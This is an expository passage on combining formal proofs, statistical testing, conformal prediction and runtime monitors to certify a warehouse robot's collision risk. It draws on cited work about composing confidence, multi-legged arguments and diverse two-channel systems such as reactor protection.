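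The belief update also assumes that reading errors at different steps are independent once the states are known. Suppose the network reports an empty aisle 95 per cent of the time when the aisle is empty and 5 per cent of the time when a person is there, and suppose both cases are equally likely at first. After three reports of an empty aisle, the robot calculates a probability of about 0.015 per cent that someone is there. But if the errors come from glare that lasts through all three images, the second and third reports add no information, and the correct probability is still 5 per cent. Wider intervals do not fix this, because each one concerns a single reading.

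### Shields around moving people

The same combination works when the uncertainty is about where pedestrians will be. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds a new shield at every step. The robot moves on a grid and can locate itself only to within a block of four cells, but it observes the pedestrians' current positions exactly. A neural network predicts their positions three steps ahead, and adaptive conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction.

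The program works backwards from the third step. It keeps the positions that lie outside all the margins then, followed by the positions at the second step from which some action is certain to lead to one of the kept positions, and so on. Since the robot's exact position is uncertain, the program does this for sets of possible positions, and the planner discards any action that could lead outside the permitted sets. This added 0.07 seconds to a planning time of 0.28 seconds per step.

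The adaptive part had very little effect with the settings used in the experiments. The program calculates each margin from the last 30 errors, and at a target miss rate of 5 per cent it uses the largest of them. Each miss lowers the adjustable level by less than 0.001, so it would take about 23 misses in close succession before the formula gave a larger margin.

Sheng and colleagues tested the shield on recordings of real pedestrians, with 35 to 200 people in the scene and 100 runs for each setting. The robot kept the required distance 95.1 to 98.8 per cent of the time with the full shield, 93.1 to 96.9 per cent with a shield that used the predictions without margins, and 87.2 to 94.4 per cent with no shield.

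Their theorem also concerns an average over time and assumes that the robot's sampled belief about its own position is accurate. An average of 95 per cent permits a violation on every trip. In the scene with 200 pedestrians, the robot took about 74 seconds to reach its destination and was too close to someone for 4.9 per cent of that time, or about 3.6 seconds per trip. The required distance was half a grid cell, and the closest approach on a trip averaged a quarter of a cell.

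## What a combined certificate assumes

A shield built from samples and a shield that works on calibrated camera images both depend on a proof and on data. Whether combining the two helps or hurts the operator depends on how engineers do it. They can use the statistics to supply a premise of the proof, use the proof and the statistics as separate arguments for the same claim, or build two safety mechanisms, either of which can prevent the accident.

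### One part supplies a premise of the other

Engineers call two arguments joined in this way an argument in series. Their failure probabilities add, as do their error probabilities, and all the assumptions of both must hold at the same time.

Suppose the warehouse robot's certificate has three components:

- **Camera.** On 781 test trips, the set of possible states always contained the true one. With 98 per cent confidence, the camera misleads the shield on at most 0.5 per cent of trips.
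- **Wheels.** On 4,603 test trips, the wheels always followed their commands closely enough. With 99 per cent confidence, they fail to do so on at most 0.1 per cent of trips.
- **Shield.** The engineers learned intervals for the transition probabilities with 98 per cent confidence. They proved that, if the camera and the wheels work, every permitted policy collides on at most 0.4 per cent of trips.

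A trip can end in a collision only if the camera fails, the wheels fail, or both work and the robot collides anyway. The total risk is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 per cent. This bound can be false only if at least one of the three samples was unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 per cent. Neither sum assumes independence, which would lower the risk bound only to 0.997 per cent.

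The 5 per cent does not cover doubts about the assumptions. The operator may be 95 per cent sure that future trips resemble the test trips, 95 per cent sure that the brakes will not wear, and 90 per cent sure that the model lists every possible next state. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes two rules for combining such judgements. If the judgements are independent, the operator can multiply them, which gives 81 per cent. Otherwise the operator adds the doubts, 5 + 5 + 10, and subtracts the total from 100, which gives 80 per cent.

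Bloomfield and Rushby had used both rules but no longer recommend either for general use, because the resulting confidence falls with every layer of an argument and hardly depends on how the argument works. When several claims support one conclusion in different ways, having more of them should raise confidence. Adding the doubts still gives a valid worst case when all the premises must hold. By this method, an argument with 20 such premises needs an average confidence of 99.75 per cent per premise to reach 95 per cent overall. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which analyses part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, conjectures that such high confidence in individual premises would be very hard to achieve, especially when they concern future events.

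The sums also assume that each component's guarantee is exactly the premise the proof needs. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) treat how guarantees pass from a learned component to the whole system as an open research question.

### What the longer argument buys

For one frozen policy and one length of trip, a direct test of 299 clean trips takes less work and relies on fewer assumptions. The combined certificate is worth the extra work when the engineers want a claim that the test cannot support.

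One such claim concerns policies that the robot has not learned yet. The learned intervals cover these policies, but the camera and wheel tests cover only the policy the robot followed on its trips. The combined certificate covers future policies only if every statistical component does, which here would require error bounds that hold for each state individually.

The other gain is a longer horizon. To certify a collision risk of 1 per cent for a whole day by direct testing, the engineers would need 299 days without a collision. With a learned model, they can reuse the same samples to compute a shield for all 4,000 decisions of a day. The confidence does not fall, because whether the intervals contain the true probabilities does not depend on the horizon. But the risk still adds up over the steps. With 20,000 samples of each kind, the shield allowed 12 creeps per trip, and it now allows only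 12 per day. Even that requires the model to rule out collisions while the robot stands still.

### Checking the premises during operation

Some premises fail only occasionally. For example, dust on the floor invalidates the braking figure until someone cleans it up. A monitor that estimates whether each premise currently holds could signal the robot to stop relying on the proof when one fails.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work out what to monitor for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its proof has six assumptions:

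- The vehicle is in a state from which the verification succeeded.
- It moves as the equations predict.
- Its obstacle detector measures distance with a bounded error.
- Its reading of the pipeline's position has a bounded error.
- The detector never misses an obstacle.
- The detector never reports an obstacle that is not there.

The six assumptions do not all matter at once. When the detector reports an obstacle, the assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant. When it reports none, the assumptions about false reports and distance errors are irrelevant, which leaves four. If confidence in each assumption is 95 per cent, adding the 5 per cent doubts gives 80 per cent confidence in all four together, compared with 70 per cent for all six.

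The same murky water can cause several of these assumptions to fail, so Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the confidences. In a later paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, they prove what multiplication achieves for two assumptions under certain conditions. The main one is that the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. If each monitor's estimate is wrong by at most e₁ and e₂ respectively, and the product of the two estimates is x, both assumptions hold with probability at least

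(x − e₁) · (x − e₂),

provided that x is at least as large as both errors. With a product of 99 per cent and errors of 1 percentage point, the guarantee is only 96 per cent.

Ruchkin and colleagues say that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. The opposite is true for two assumptions that must both hold. Suppose each holds 90 per cent of the time, so the product is 81 per cent. If dust always breaks both together, both hold 90 per cent of the time, and the product is too low. If they never fail together, both hold only 80 per cent of the time, and the product is slightly too high. A shared cause is dangerous when one sensor is a backup for another. If each sensor works 90 per cent of the time and they always fail together, at least one works 90 per cent of the time, but assuming independence would give 99 per cent.

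A further theorem shows that if the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most e, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. The monitor can also be too pessimistic, since the system may stay safe after an assumption fails. Counting errors in both directions, the average error is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where e₁ limits how often runs outside the model are safe anyway, e₂ limits how often runs that fit the model but break the assumptions are safe anyway, and e₃ is the monitor's own average error.

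Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle whose fin sometimes sticks. They measured how well each monitor distinguished safe from unsafe runs by the probability that it scored a safe case higher than an unsafe one. For the car, this was 0.78 for the product, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, it was 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66. But when they sorted the product's outputs into ten bands, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst band of each study. A monitor with errors this large cannot support a 1 per cent limit, but it can still signal when the robot should slow down. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not as the final check on safety.

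### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers can also use the proof and the test as separate arguments for the same claim. They prove that every policy behind the shield meets the 1 per cent limit, and they separately test the final policy on 299 trips. The claim then loses its support only if both arguments are unsound. Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this with the old practice of building safety-critical equipment from diverse parts in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. A British defence standard of 1997 suggested this pairing of logical proof and statistical testing.

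If the operator has 10 per cent doubt about each argument and the doubts are independent, the probability that both are unsound is 1 per cent. Now suppose that the engineers used the same simulator to learn the shield's probabilities and to run the 299 trips, and that half of the doubt about each argument concerns that simulator. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, both arguments fail. The probability that both are unsound is then about 5.3 per cent, nearly all of it from the simulator.

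A shared requirement has the same effect. If the engineers define a collision as contact between the robot's base and a person, neither the proof nor the test counts a box falling on someone as a collision. If the operator doesn't know how the doubts are related, the operator can claim only that the probability that both arguments are unsound is no higher than the smaller of the two doubts.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models how two arguments together support the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, the occasions when it has to act. The first argument is a proof that the system meets its written specification. The second is a long test without failures, in which a procedure called the oracle judges whether each result is correct. An assessor starts with beliefs about whether the specification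 and the oracle are correct and updates them by Bayes' rule.

With one set of beliefs, either argument alone leaves 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the doubts would have given only 1.4 per cent.

Another example shows the effect of a mistake shared by the specification and the oracle. The assessor is 80 per cent sure that the specification is correct, the proof technique never errs against a correct specification, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is 0.02 per cent if the assessor believes the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8 per cent if the assessor believes it is always wrong in that case.

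### When more good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found beliefs under which a second supporting argument does harm.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each argument raises confidence by itself, but adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04 to 3.3 per cent.

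In the model, a successful proof is evidence that the specification is wrong. Every system passes a proof against a wrong specification. Almost no imperfect system passes against a correct one, and the assessor initially thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of systems built to a correct specification are perfect. Success is therefore much more likely if the specification is wrong, and the assessor's probability that it is wrong rises from 0.04 per cent after the tests to 3.7 per cent after the proof. In this example a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test record also loses most of its value as evidence.

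Engineers would similarly suspect a mistake in the list of collision states if a proof succeeded for a shield that lets the robot drive at full speed towards people. Favourable evidence can lower confidence even when there is only one argument. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because such a clean record suggests that the oracle is missing failures. In the same way, a robot that never logs even a light touch may have a broken contact sensor.

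Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in the table's example seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real assessors hold beliefs like these. They found no case in which tests that raised confidence by themselves lowered it when added to a successful proof. The assumption that a wrong specification always lets a system pass is deliberately pessimistic. Their results still show that two supporting arguments are not always better than one.

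### Two channels

Diversity has a firmer mathematical basis when it is built into the system as well as the safety argument. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either channel can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The second channel is much simpler and uses no software.

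Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two such channels. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of A makes it more likely that the demand is a hard one and that B fails as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, repeat this warning. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect, where a perfect channel is one that never fails in a safety-critical way, however long it operates. The derivation has four steps:

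1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect and A fails.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time that A does. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is perfect was settled when the engineers built it, and does not depend on the demand that happens to arrive. Once the two probabilities are known, the events are independent.

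If A fails with probability p_A on a random demand and B is imperfect with probability p_B, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A · p_B.

Suppose the robot's policy, acting alone, collides on 1 per cent of trips, and the engineers are 90 per cent sure that a second channel is perfect. The bound on the combined system's collision rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 trip in 1,000. Showing this directly by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take 2,995 collision-free trips.

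The bound also helps over long periods. In the first day's 200 trips, the second channel cuts the probability of a collision from 87 per cent to at most 8.7 per cent. The probability that the robot ever collides is at most 10 per cent, however many trips it makes, because a perfect B prevents every collision.

### Is a shield a second channel?

A policy behind a shield looks like such a system, with the policy as A and the shield as B, but several of the bound's assumptions are hard to meet.

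The product applies only if the shield, B, is possibly perfect, meaning that it excludes collisions altogether when its model is right. A shield that tolerates some risk does not meet this condition. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent probability of being right, and the shield then limits collisions to 1 per cent of trips. When the model is wrong, the policy alone still collides on 1 per cent. The combined bound is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the shield has not improved it.

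B is perfect only if everything it needs is perfect, including its sensors. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect machine-learning model, or even a possibly perfect one, exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. A shield that reads its state from a neural network would therefore have a p_B close to 1. If the policy uses the same camera, one bad image can defeat both the policy and the shield. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. The accident resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings, and that software had no diverse backup.

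The figure for A must describe the policy without the shield. A robot trained behind a shield may never learn to stop for people, because the shield always stops it. If the robot would collide on 10 per cent of trips by itself, the bound is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Engineers must switch the shield off to measure A, which is safe only in a simulator or with dummies. When the shield intervenes, it also changes the situations the policy encounters later in the trip, so the measured rate may no longer apply.

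The system must also have a safe state. A reactor is safe once it shuts down, but a robot that stops in front of a forklift may not be. Littlewood and Rushby analyse such unwanted interventions separately, because a second channel reduces failures to act but can add unnecessary actions.

The design that comes closest is a simple device with its own laser scanner, which cuts the power whenever something comes within braking distance. It has little software and only one task, so 90 per cent confidence that it is perfect is at least plausible. But it would stop the robot far more often than a shield that calculates risks.

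The product p_A × p_B holds when both values are known, but assessors only have beliefs about them. Suppose an assessor thinks the engineering team was equally likely to have been careful, giving values of 0.002 and 0.02, or careless, giving 0.018 and 0.18. The averages are 0.01 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.001, but the average of the two products is 0.00164. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can obtain a conservative bound from estimates of only three quantities. None of these can be estimated by counting trips alone, because assessors have to judge whether a channel is perfect from its design and the process that produced it.

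### How a false premise would show

The assumptions also differ in how soon an error in them is noticed. If the robot's conformal margin should fail on 1 per cent of trips but fails on 5 per cent, a day with 200 trips produces about 10 misses instead of 2, usually without an accident. If the camera's set of possible states omits the true one, the robot gets no sign of the error, so the engineers need a second sensor or people to check the images. A hazard missing from the model may go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

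The table compares the main methods with the two kinds of combined shield, for the warehouse robot.

| Method | What is guaranteed | Per what unit | Premises | How a false premise would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on a given model | Collision risk within the limit for every permitted policy | A trip, or any horizon the proof covers | The probabilities, states and requirement are right, and the robot reads its state correctly | People or brakes behave in ways the model calls rare or impossible |
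| Trial-based test | With confidence 1 − β, a collision rate of at most ε for the tested policy | A trip | Test trips are independent, and future trips come from the same distribution | More collisions than expected, or logs that show new conditions |
| Scenario approach | With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of new cases breaks the design | A case like the sampled ones, such as an emergency stop | Samples are independent and come from the deployment distribution; the basic bound also needs a convex problem | Too many stops exceed the clearance, often without a collision |
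| Conformal prediction | The margin contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets | A prediction, or a trip if each trip has one score | Calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable | Too many people walk outside their predicted regions |
| Shield on a learned model | With confidence 1 − β, collision risk within the limit for every permitted policy | A trip, or any horizon the proof covers | Samples are independent, the probabilities do not change, and the states and possible transitions are complete | Observed frequencies leave their intervals, or a next state appears that the model excludes |
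| Shield on calibrated perception | Risk of at most the proof's limit plus the probability of a wrong state set | An image, or a trip if each trip has one score | All the proof's premises except perfect perception, and calibration images like those the shielded robot takes | Checks against a second sensor or human labels; otherwise perhaps only a collision |
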